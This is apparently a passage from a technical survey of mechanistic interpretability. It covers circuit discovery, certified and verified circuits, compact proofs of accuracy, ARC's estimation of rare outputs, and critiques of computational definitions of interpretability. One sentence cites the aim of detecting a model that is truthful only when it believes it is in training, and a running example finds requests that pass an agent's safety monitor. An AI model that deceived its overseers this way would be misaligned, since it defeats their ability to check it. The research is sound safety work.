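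A search can find a good network circuit, but the score used to choose among the results may favor a worse one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares network circuits of equal size that the same method found for the same task. Faithfulness scores sometimes ranked the worse one higher. Among the misranked pairs in one setting, choosing the network circuit with the higher score reduced performance on new inputs by an average of 11.75 percentage points. The method had already found the better network circuit, so the complexity of the search cannot explain the loss. Current software tries to catch such problems with several tests. For example, *CircuitKIT* (2026) uses more than one kind of ablation, repeats the search on new samples, and checks whether a network circuit also works on a related dataset.

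### Many network circuits for one behaviour

The monitor has two smallest circuits for $e$, although researchers often write about "the" circuit for a task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the alternatives in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that reproduce XOR perfectly.

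For each of these, they also found an average of 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates. The interpretations can contradict each other. One might describe the network as computing "$a$ or $b$, but not both", and another as computing "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks.

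The same problem occurs in networks larger than these toy ones. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid network circuits in its last few layers alone. In GPT-2, Chen and colleagues searched for a second IOI network circuit while penalizing any overlap with the first. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share 96. Each gets every test sentence right when all connections outside it are set to zero.

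Network circuits can use different connections and still implement the same algorithm. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task that only requires copying a sequence, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialized, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of the performance. Chen and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from GPT-2. Their 20 circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) have only 11 connections in common, but those 11 reach over 90% accuracy.

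*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components are similar across examples but also across tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples.

Méloux and colleagues point out that several valid explanations may be acceptable for predicting or controlling a model. Any sufficient network circuit can be used to predict the model's behaviour on the inputs it covers. But someone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour has to ask an ablation or robustness query, because the behaviour might survive the loss of one sufficient network circuit.

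For example, Chen and colleagues ran a robustness test with a tested set of size three on the IOI circuit, removing each subset of its three connections from the full model. Removing any one connection left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. An engineer who tested the connections only one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

### Whether trained networks are easier than the worst case

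Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have some structure that makes network circuits easy to find. Their example is redundancy. If many circuits support a behaviour, a search is more likely to find one, but that circuit is then only one of many competing explanations. They add that the evidence available to them is against helpful structure, and that even if it exists, researchers would have to describe it before they could design algorithms with guarantees.

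Their evidence is the mixed record of existing search methods, but much of that record has other causes, such as local datasets and misleading scores. The later results on GPT-2 suggest that redundancy does help with the local query. Among the model's about 32,500 candidate connections, researchers found a three-connection network circuit that handles most IOI sentences. Their second point has held up better, because nobody has identified a property of trained networks that would make the global queries tractable, and the abundance of network circuits in GPT-2 creates the ambiguity they describe.

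Another option is to replace the query with an easier one. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) predicts each component's activity as a weighted sum of the activity of earlier components, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The nonzero weights are the circuit's connections. This method requires only one ordinary run of the model per example and no interventions. On a benchmark with known network circuits, it was about as accurate as the best intervention-based methods and much faster.

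However, the method does not test whether the model behaves the same without the connections it leaves out, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee faithfulness. A safety engineer could use it to decide where to look, but would still have to remove the suspected components and test how the model behaves.

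## Mechanistic explanations that come with proofs

Researchers usually test a network circuit on a list of inputs, so the circuit may stop matching the network when an input changes slightly. A proof covering a whole set of inputs would rule this out for that set. Understanding the mechanism might also reduce the computation a proof needs. For example, an engineer who knows that a network finds the largest of four numbers by attending to the larger ones may be able to prove its accuracy without running it on every input.

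### Network circuits that hold across a region

Suppose again that the monitor reads scores between 0 and 1 from four detectors. On $e = (1,1,1,0)$, the unit $h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_3 - 1)$ is a sufficient network circuit by itself, because it outputs 1 and the monitor blocks at 1 or above. If the third score drops to 0.95, $h_2$ outputs 0.95 and this network circuit allows the request. The full monitor still blocks it, because $h_1$ outputs 1. The network circuit $\{h_1, h_2\}$ blocks whenever every score is within 0.05 of $e$, because its two units then add up to at least 1.8.

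Hadad and colleagues call a network circuit *input-robust* if, for every input in a stated region, its output stays within a chosen distance $\delta$ of the full network's output when the removed components are fixed at constants such as zero. In the region around $e$, the removed units $h_3$ and $h_4$ can each output at most 0.05, so $\{h_1, h_2\}$ is input-robust for $\delta = 0.1$.

A *patching-robust* network circuit must give nearly the same output on a fixed input when the removed components are set to any values they take in the region. Suppose the region is all 16 yes/no requests and only the decision has to stay the same. On $e$, $\{h_1\}$ passes because $h_1$ outputs 1 and the other units can only add to the total. On the allowed request $(0,1,1,0)$, the network circuit needs all four hidden units, because each outputs 1 on some request and a single 1 would make the monitor block.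 If the removed units were set to zero instead, a network circuit with no hidden units would get this request right. How much of the network seems to matter therefore depends on the replacement values.

A verifier normally checks one network at a time. To compare a circuit with the full network, Hadad and colleagues join the two into one larger network, which they call a *siamese encoding*. For input-robustness, both halves read the same input, and the verifier checks that their outputs never differ by more than $\delta$. For patching-robustness, the circuit reads the fixed input, while the full network reads any input in the region and supplies the values of the components removed from the circuit.

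They tested this on four small networks: three image classifiers and TaxiNet, which predicts a number from an image. A greedy search removed components one at a time, checking each removal either on sampled inputs or with a proof from the verifier α,β-CROWN. Each circuit had to work for small changes to three images.

| Network | Components | Size with sampled checks | Robust with sampled checks | Size with verifier | Time with verifier |
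|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampled checks took less than half a second, but most of the resulting network circuits failed somewhere in the region. On average, adding one to three components made them robust. The search for patching-robust circuits took up to 90 minutes. On CIFAR-10 it kept 66 of the 72 filters, so the proven explanation leaves out only six of them.

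If anything, these proofs add to the computation needed for the original safety query. One greedy pass over 72 filters takes 72 verifier calls on the joined network, while a single call on the original network could settle a safety query about the same region. The extra computation could be worthwhile for someone with many queries about that region. If a network circuit stays within $\delta$ of the network, any limit that the circuit's output respects by a margin of at least $\delta$ also holds for the network, so later queries could use the smaller circuit, much as queries use a compiled form. The experiments do not measure whether this saves time overall.

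### Four levels of minimality

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" using a network with six nodes and two yes/no inputs. Node $v_1$ copies the second input, $x_2$, while $v_2$ and $v_3$ both copy the first. Nodes $v_4$ and $v_5$ each compute the XOR of the two inputs, and $v_6$ is always 0. The network's output is the XOR of all six nodes. Since $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, the network outputs $x_2$.

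| Level | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular node breaks the network circuit | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of nodes breaks it | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working network circuit has fewer nodes | $\{v_1\}$ |

The paper's example of the weakest level is $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$, but this set is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five nodes changes the output. The full network is a better example because $v_6$ can be removed without changing the output.

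In $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$, the nodes $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel each other out, so they can be removed together but not separately. A search that removes one component at a time therefore gets stuck at this set. Repeating the search until no single component can be removed guarantees only local minimality, and it can take 2,628 checks for 72 filters.

Adding a node can break a working network circuit. For example, the node $v_1$ alone outputs $x_2$, but $\{v_1, v_2\}$ does not. A test is *monotone* if adding components never breaks a circuit that passes it. With a monotone test, one greedy pass gives a subset-minimal network circuit, just as the deletion method does for sufficient reasons. Hadad and colleagues prove that a test requiring both input-robustness and patching-robustness is monotone under two conditions. The patching region must contain the input region, and any combination of component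 values drawn from different inputs in the patching region must also occur on a single input there. Putting a component back then gives it a value that the patching test has already covered.

The condition on mixtures is hard to satisfy. The monitor's units $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ all output 1 on the request $(1,1,1,1)$, and $h_4$ outputs 0 on many other requests. But no yes/no request makes the first three units output 1 and $h_4$ output 0, because the first three all output 1 only when all four features are present, and $h_4$ then outputs 1 too.

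When the test is monotone, the hitting-set duality between sufficient and contrastive explanations has a counterpart inside the network. A *blocking set* is a set of components whose removal from the full network breaks the behaviour. A smallest network circuit is a smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set. For the monitor on $e$, with removed units set to zero, the only minimal blocking set is $\{h_1, h_2\}$, so either unit alone is a smallest network circuit.

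Hadad and colleagues use this to judge how good the greedy results are. Their algorithm removes each component on its own, then every pair and every group of three, and records the removals that break the behaviour as blocking sets. For the 31 neurons of the MNIST network, this takes at most 4,991 checks, many of which can run in parallel. Any working network circuit must be at least as large as the smallest set that contains a component from every recorded blocking set. In some of the runs on 50 MNIST images, the greedy search reached this limit, which proves that no smaller network circuit exists for those images.

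### Stability when the dataset changes

A verified network circuit still depends on the images the researcher started from. *Certified Circuits* limits how much a few changes to those images can affect the circuit. The method deletes each image with probability $p$, runs any circuit-discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeats this many times. It includes a component that appears in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs, excludes one absent from more than a fraction $\tau$, and otherwise abstains.

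Suppose somebody changes $r$ examples. A run is unaffected if it happens to delete all of the changed examples, which has probability $p^r$. The changes can therefore shift a component's share of the runs by at most $1 - p^r$. A component that started above $\tau$ keeps a majority as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \geq 1/2$. The largest whole number that satisfies this is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

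With $p = \tau = 0.9$, the guarantee covers four changed examples. The method estimates each share from a limited number of runs, so the guarantee also holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

The paper's theorem also states that the decision itself stays the same, but this can fail. Suppose the search includes a component whenever at least one of 22 examples survives the deletions. With $p = 0.9$, the component appears in 90.2% of runs. If one of the 22 examples is removed from the dataset, the share falls to 89.1% and the method abstains. The component is then no longer included in the circuit, even though it still appears in a majority of runs, as the calculation guarantees.

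The method needs no verifier, so it works on much larger models. In GPT-2, it produced circuits with up to 80% fewer connections than uncertified ones and equal or better accuracy. In image models, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images rose by up to 56% with up to 41% fewer neurons. The certificate covers only the stability of the search, not these measured gains. A search can be perfectly stable and still explain nothing, for example if it always returns the same ten neurons.

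### Shorter proofs of accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured directly whether understanding a model reduces the computation needed to answer a query about it. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head and 8,320 parameters. The query is the highest accuracy that one can prove over all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) inputs.

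A proof in this setting consists of a program that computes a number $b$ from the network's weights and a theorem that $b$ never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The theorem is short, so the proof's length is roughly the number of operations the program performs. Proofs range in length from one whose program just outputs 0, which is always a valid but useless bound, to one whose program runs the network on every input and gets its exact accuracy.

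Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks solve the task. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. On the input 12, 11, 10, 5, the number 12 gets about 73% of the attention. The head then copies each number into the output in proportion to the attention that number gets. Two other parts of the network, one that handles the order of the numbers and one that passes the last number directly to the output, have little effect.

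This structure allows a much shorter proof. The head's output is a weighted average, so its behaviour on a mixture of numbers lies between its behaviour on simpler inputs. For example, the network is right on the input 3, 7, 20, 5 if it is right on every input whose last number is 5, whose largest is 20 and whose other numbers are either all 3 or all 7. The program then only has to consider three numbers at a time: the largest, the last and one other.

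To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues consider two numbers at a time and assume the worst about the rest, which can make the bound much less accurate. Suppose the network's margin is $f + g$, where $f = 10y$ and $g = 10(1-y) \pm 1$ for an unknown $y$ that is 0 or 1. The margin is always at least 9. Minimizing the two parts separately gives a lower bound of only $0 + (-1) = -1$, because the two minimums use different values of $y$. Moving the average of $g$ into the first part gives $10y + 10(1-y) = 10$, and the remainder is at least $-1$, so the lower bound is 9 again. This is the averaging step in the table.

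| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$, or 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | $2^{25}$, or 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | $2^{21}$, or 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without the averaging step | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Two at a time, with simplified matrices | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
| Simplified matrices and cruder error limits | $2^{22}$ | 0.0003% |

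The three-number proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and loses less than five percentage points. The next reduction in operations is only by a factor of 16, and it loses another 25 points.

Gross and colleagues also counted the numbers each proof leaves unexplained, which one would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour completely. The count falls from $2^{30}$ for the exhaustive proof to $2^{14}$ for the three-number proof and about $2^{13}$ for the shortest ones. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was usually tighter for networks that fit the explanation better. Researchers can therefore grade an explanation by trying to build a proof from it, which is harder to do with a faithfulness score that depends on the chosen examples.

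The program gives a valid bound for any weights. If the explanation is wrong for a network, the bound is still valid but low, much as an incomplete verifier may return "unknown". If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, some networks have no short safety proof. The compact proofs approach relies on the unproven assumption that trained networks are not among them.

### Why unexplained errors spoil the bounds

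The attention pattern is a product of several matrices. One direction in the product, which tracks the size of the number, is about 620 times stronger than the next, so keeping only this direction causes little error. The whole product takes a lot of computation, so Gross and colleagues also tried to simplify each matrix before multiplying. Because they had no explanation of how the separate errors combine, they had to assume the worst case. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the bound on accuracy useless.

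An example shows how the gap arises. Suppose 100 unexplained terms are each $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, and the network gives the right answer as long as their total stays between $-3$ and $3$. If the signs are independent and random, the total is usually around 1 in size and exceeds 3 in size about once in 400 times. A proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for a total of 10 in size. In a deep network, the worst case for one layer then becomes the starting point for the next. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation of why such errors don't build up.

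The bound also answers a weaker query than the one about the company's deletion rule. An accuracy of at least 95.3% allows up to about 790,000 wrong answers, while the networks make about 13,000 on average. The same approach works for any score, including one that marks unsafe outputs, but a proof that no input leads to an unsafe output could not rely on loose error limits.

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2025), which shares an author with the work on compact proofs, applied the approach to networks with one hidden layer that learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Its proofs were about three times faster than running every input. This speedup is tiny compared with the one for the largest-number task, partly because there are only 14,400 inputs to check. The proofs established an accuracy of at least 95% for fewer than half of the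 networks. Explanations from earlier research gave no useful bounds on the same task, which suggests that they missed part of the mechanism.

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with a typical one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has made this its main line of work. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal. A developer wants to know how often a model will trigger a program that flags catastrophic outputs, but sampling takes far too long if catastrophes are rare.

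Suppose the program flags an output only when three conditions all hold, and each holds in one run in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating this probability directly by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs, while about three million are enough to estimate the three conditions' probabilities separately.

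Neyman and colleagues expect that the explanation of a network may be as large and unreadable as the network itself, and that an algorithm, rather than a person, will read it and compute the estimate. They conjecture that such an algorithm can always do at least as well as sampling, which they call the *matching sampling principle*. The summary of a talk by an ARC researcher, *Low probability estimation*, proposes the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. Like the definition of Barceló and colleagues, this definition would measure understanding by how much computation it saves.

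ARC's clearest success so far is on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) takes a particular network with random weights and estimates its average output over random inputs without running it. For one unit, the calculation is short. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and follow the standard bell curve, $3a + 4b$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. The average of $\mathrm{relu}(3a + 4b)$ is then $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 1.99. Sampling would need about 85,000 runs to get a typical error of 0.01.

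After the first layer, the values no longer follow a bell curve, but each unit in the next layer adds up many of them, which brings the sum close to a bell curve again. The algorithm tracks the remaining differences through *cumulants*. The first cumulants are the averages of the units, and the second are their variances and covariances. Higher cumulants describe departures from a bell curve, for which they would all be zero. The algorithm computes the effect of each weight matrix on the cumulants exactly and approximates the effect of each activation function with polynomials. If it tracks cumulants up to order $K$ in a network with $n$ units per layer, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$.

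For a typical error of $\varepsilon$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is at most about $1/n$ and the number of layers is fixed. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and experiments with ReLU agree with it. With 256 units per layer, the algorithm was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. For eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations, and Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the unoptimized code often takes longer to run than sampling.

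Rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that the average output equaled the probability of exceeding a threshold. Using about as much compute as 5,700 samples would take, their algorithm estimated probabilities near two in a million with an error below 30%. Drawing that many samples directly would almost certainly produce no such event.

### Why an estimate is not a proof

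Wu and colleagues' theorem bounds the algorithm's error on average over random weights, but not for any particular network. Whoever chooses the weights can also exploit what the algorithm ignores. For example, suppose that $a$ and $b$ are independent and equally likely to be 1 or $-1$, and that $c = ab$. Each pair is uncorrelated, so an algorithm that tracks only averages and covariances treats all three as independent. It would estimate a probability of 1/8 that all three are 1, when the true probability is 1/4, and a probability of 1/8 that all three are $-1$, which can never happen.

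The third cumulant is enough to detect the connection in this example, but training could produce patterns that involve many more units, and tracking every high-order cumulant would take far too long. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to give the algorithm *advice* about which patterns to track and to update that advice after every training step. Nobody has shown how to do this for trained networks in general. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough just to match sampling on a 432-parameter network from *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny trained networks.

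Some earlier evidence comes from trained transformers with up to four layers, in which ARC's researchers estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling did. The advantage came mostly from better sampling, since their best method was *importance sampling*, which still runs the model but favours inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for this choice.

Depth is a problem even for random weights. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that the new methods break down as networks get deeper, and invites others to improve them. The first phase used random networks with 32 layers of 256 units. One contestant's report, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, describes spending most of the effort on analysing the weights before finding that improved sampling worked better. That contestant's final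 entry was 2.2 times as accurate as the organisers' sampling baseline for the same computation. Another entry, described in *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026), samples through the first 31 layers and uses analysis mainly for the last one. Both entries relied on running the network, though two entries are too few to settle what is possible.

Another difficulty is that the calculations start from an input distribution with a known formula, while the requests people send to a chatbot are known only through examples. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists this among the problems still to be solved.

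Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, says that the programme depends on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He says that reaching those goals would let a developer predict, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

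### Which queries these methods answer

| Work | Query | Guarantee | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadad and colleagues | Does this network circuit match the network throughout a region? | Proof | Trained image network with 72 filters |
| *Certified Circuits* | Would the search still favour this component after a few changes to the dataset? | Holds with a chosen confidence | GPT-2 small, about 124 million parameters |
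| Gross and colleagues | What accuracy does the network have at least? | Proof, possibly with a loose bound | Trained transformer with 8,320 parameters |
| Wu and colleagues | What is the average output, or the probability of a rare one? | Small error on average over random weights | Random network with 12 hidden layers, about 850,000 weights |

Showing that the company's rule about deletions always holds requires a proof that covers every request, which neither a stable search nor a good estimate provides. An estimate might still be the better choice for a large language model, because no verifier can handle one. A company that can only estimate the risk of a rare failure would benefit greatly from a method that can estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling.

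None of these results moves a query on ReLU networks or transformers into a lower complexity class. They reduce computation by using information about particular networks, such as the attention pattern that Gross and colleagues found, or by assuming that the weights are random. The comparison should also include the work of obtaining that information. For the largest-number task, people obtained it by studying one network in detail, and the same explanation then applied to all 151 networks.

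## What the definition captures and what it misses

People meant several things by "interpretable" long before anyone measured it by computation. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) divides the meanings into two groups. *Transparency* concerns how a model works, while *post-hoc explanation* concerns what else one can learn from it, such as the reasons for a decision. Lipton considers transparency at three levels. The first is *simulatability*, which *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) restates as a person's ability to reasonably inspect the whole model at once and calculate its output. The second is *decomposability*, which means that each part of the model, such as a weight, makes sense by itself. The third is *algorithmic transparency*, which concerns the training algorithm.

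Barceló and colleagues describe their queries as post-hoc, so c-interpretability makes part of the second group precise. Most objections to the definition concern its relation to the first group.

### The ranking changes with the query

Finding a smallest sufficient reason is computationally easier for perceptrons than for decision trees, but exact counting is harder. The definition therefore doesn't establish which of the two is more interpretable overall. Barceló and colleagues concede that their results depend on the choice of queries, and they leave a more general approach that doesn't rely on specific queries as a challenging problem for future research.

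A defender can reply that people's purposes differ in the same way, so no single ranking could serve everyone. The comparison also becomes more stable when it covers more queries. Audemard and colleagues define the *computational intelligibility* of a model class as the set of queries that are tractable on it. One class is at least as intelligible as another if its set contains the other's. All nine queries they consider are tractable on decision trees, and by this standard decision trees rank above decision lists whichever of the nine a user cares about.

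Someone still has to choose which queries go on the list. If the list includes finding the smallest sufficient reason, only nine of its ten queries are tractable on decision trees. A query language such as FOIL makes the choice less arbitrary, because we can ask whether every query in the language is tractable on a class, as it is for some narrow OBDDs. But FOIL can't express some queries, including any that compare the sizes of explanations. The objection therefore applies to anyone who calls a class interpretable without saying for which queries, but it matters little to a company that already has a safety query.

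### Huge models can count as interpretable

The definition measures running time relative to the size of the model, so it can favor lookup tables even when they are too large to store, as they would be with 400 features. A table for $n$ features lists the output for each of the $N = 2^n$ inputs. Counting the blocked inputs takes one pass over the $N$ rows. An algorithm can find a smallest sufficient reason by trying all $2^n = N$ sets of features. Checking each set takes one pass, so the search takes about $N^2$ steps, which is polynomial in the size of the table. The same query is NP-complete on decision trees, so if P ≠ NP, lookup tables are strictly more c-interpretable than decision trees for this query.

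The remedy is to measure query time relative to the size of the model the user started with. For example, a ReLU network with 400 hidden units can compute whether an odd number of 400 features are present. An equivalent decision tree is enormous, but an equivalent OBDD needs only 799 nodes because it only tracks whether the count so far is odd. Relative to the network's size, counting the inputs that produce a given output takes exponential time on the tree and very little on the OBDD. Darwiche and Marquis already weigh succinctness against tractable queries in this way, and the lookup table does poorly by their standard.

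With this correction, a class of models can be ranked only as a replacement for something else, and probably no compiled form is a good replacement for every network. The correction also limits what the original theorems show. All four queries are easier to answer for FBDDs than for ReLU networks of about the same size, but the FBDD that replaces a particular network may be exponentially larger.

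A model can also be too large for a person to follow. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that if a model consisted of a very large number of simple rules, nobody could work out its decisions by thought alone.

### Fast answers that nobody can follow

A program can count the blocked inputs of a compiled circuit with a million nodes in well under a second. A person who handled one node per second would need more than 11 days, and would then know the total but not why it came out that way. Such a circuit is opaque by Lipton's first standard.

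For many purposes, though, people need to understand only the answer. The company wants to know whether its monitor allows a deletion outside the agent's folder, and the request $(0,1,1,0)$ settles that for anyone, no matter how the program found it. But understanding the answer is practical only if the answer is short. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people were most accurate with at most 8 concepts per explanation, and the largest group preferred fewer than 16. The verified explanations of image classifiers are far longer, with hundreds of pixels.

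A query can include such a limit. For example, "Is there a sufficient reason with at most 8 features?" is the familiar query with $k = 8$. The definition can therefore include human limits once somebody has measured them, although adding a limit does not make the search easy.

A more serious gap is that a program answers only the queries people put to it, whereas someone who understands a mechanism can think of new ones. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) ties a system's intelligibility to understanding how its behaviour depends on the factors that cause it. A program could compute any such dependency on request, for example that removing administrator rights gets $e = (1,1,1,0)$ through the monitor. Even with a million such results, the engineer would still have to work out which ones matter, a step that C-interpretability leaves out.

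People may not always be able to take the step either. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term *Explanatory Optimism* for the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalize. It describes this as an implicit assumption of the whole field.

### Readable models with hard queries

Conversely, some models are readable but hard to query. Anyone can read a perceptron's weights, yet exact counting is #P-complete when the weights are long numbers. Decision lists look even simpler but are harder to query.

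A person who reads a linear model's weights cannot count the blocked requests, but they can answer other queries. If every weight is positive, they can tell that adding a feature never turns a block into an allow. They can also see that a feature with a larger weight counts for more, and they can work out the decision on one request with a single sum. All of these queries are tractable on perceptrons, however long the weights are. Much of what people call understanding a linear model consists of answering such queries, so the definition matches that usage here. It differs on counting, where readers would be wrong to rely on their sense of understanding.

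*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang et al., 2026) reports an experiment that shows how unreliable that sense can be. A simulated AI sorted line charts into two classes by whether they contained a short peak or a short trough, and a heatmap highlighted where to look. The 200 participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more. This is the easiest query for a computer, since it takes one run of the model. Among the 51 people whose heatmaps highlighted the right place, the average score was 69%, where guessing gives 50%. Only 23 of them scored 80% or more, and of those, 12 could name the pattern the AI used, nine described a wrong one and two reported none.

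Another group saw heatmaps in which only 55% of the highlighted area covered the right place. These participants scored 52.5%, close to guessing, but 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw correct heatmaps. The heatmaps showed where the feature was but not whether it was a peak or a trough, and the training was short, so the experiment may understate what better explanations could achieve. But it shows that a correct explanation can leave many people unable to answer even the simplest query.

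*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) tested explanations made of logical rules, which are closer to the formal kind. Participants saw two explained examples each of a type of flower, mushroom and cactus, then classified six new specimens of each without help. Some participants saw every rule behind the classification. Others saw versions that merged details, such as "water or mud" for two habitats with the same effect, or that dropped details shared by every specimen. Merging details raised accuracy, and dropping them shortened answer times.

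The full and simplified rules classify all of these specimens identically, and a program could easily use either. The difference matters only to people, so comparing complexity classes cannot reveal it.

### Explanations as objects that make queries cheap

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually leave the model unchanged and produce something to accompany it, such as a list of features, a diagram or a proof. One can call this addition $E$ and measure how much it reduces the computation a query takes. This measure also works for a single model, which the original definition cannot rank, because one can count the steps directly.

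Suppose a query takes time $T$ without $E$ and time $t$ with it, finding $E$ takes time $F$, and checking it takes time $V$. Over $N$ queries, $E$ saves time if

$$F + V + Nt < NT.$$

If a verifier takes an hour per query, while compiling a circuit takes three days and each later query takes one second, compiling saves time overall from the 73rd query, provided the circuit needs no further check. Compiling for a single safety query would be a waste of time.

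$E$ has to be judged on more than the time each query takes. A note reading "this monitor is safe" is short, takes no work to produce and answers the safety query at once, but checking it takes as much work as answering the query from scratch. The request $(0,1,1,0)$ is just as short, and one run of the monitor proves that it gets through. A lookup table is easy to query but may be too large to store. A useful score therefore has to cover which queries $E$ makes easy to answer, how large $E$ is, how much work it took to find and whether anyone can check it.

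Philosophers of science judge explanations by partly similar standards. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect *explanatory virtues*, properties of an explanation that are reliable signs of its truth. One is simplicity, which they measure in three ways that can rank explanations differently: the number of entities the explanation assumes, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. Another is *falsifiability*, which requires testable predictions. *Fruitfulness* is success on data that nobody had when the explanation was made. An explanation $E$ is *hard to vary* if no small edit to it would increase

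$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k(E)$ measures its complexity. A researcher who rescues a failing explanation by adding a special case for each failure raises the first term, but pays for it in the second.

Low cost is not a virtue of an explanation in this sense, because being inexpensive to find is not evidence that the explanation is true. A company with a limited budget still has to consider the cost. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because that method takes many of the virtues into account.

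They also describe two research groups that studied the same task and proposed contradictory mechanisms. One way to choose between the mechanisms is to build a compact proof from each.

### Three kinds of explanation compared

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activity of one layer as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. If $x$ is the layer's activity, the reconstruction is

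$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the others to 0. Each entry in the dictionary is a *feature*, in a different sense from the input features of the monitor. A person or a language model then gives each one a label, such as "loud noises". The table compares such a list with a network circuit and a compiled circuit.

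| | Feature list | Network circuit | Compiled circuit (d-DNNF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries it makes cheap | Which labelled features are active on this input? | What does the model do on this task, and which parts should an engineer try removing? | Verification, counting and checking sufficient reasons, over all inputs |
| Size | Up to millions of features | From about ten components to thousands | Six tests for the monitor, exponentially many nodes for some networks |
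| Cost to find | Training a second network | A search, often followed by human study | Exponential time in the worst case |
| Can anyone check it? | On samples | On listed inputs, or by proof for small networks | Exact if the compiler is correct; an independent check is coNP-complete |

The check in the last column is hard because the compiled circuit may be one that always outputs 0, and confirming that such a circuit matches the network means proving that the network never outputs 1. In practice, users have to trust the compiler or have it record a proof as it compiles.

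Feature lists are the hardest of the three to judge because nobody knows which features an ordinary language model uses. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoided this problem by training a small language model whose layers already have the structure that an autoencoder is designed to find. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, exactly eight of which are active at a time. They trained an autoencoder with the right dictionary size and $K$ on one layer's output.

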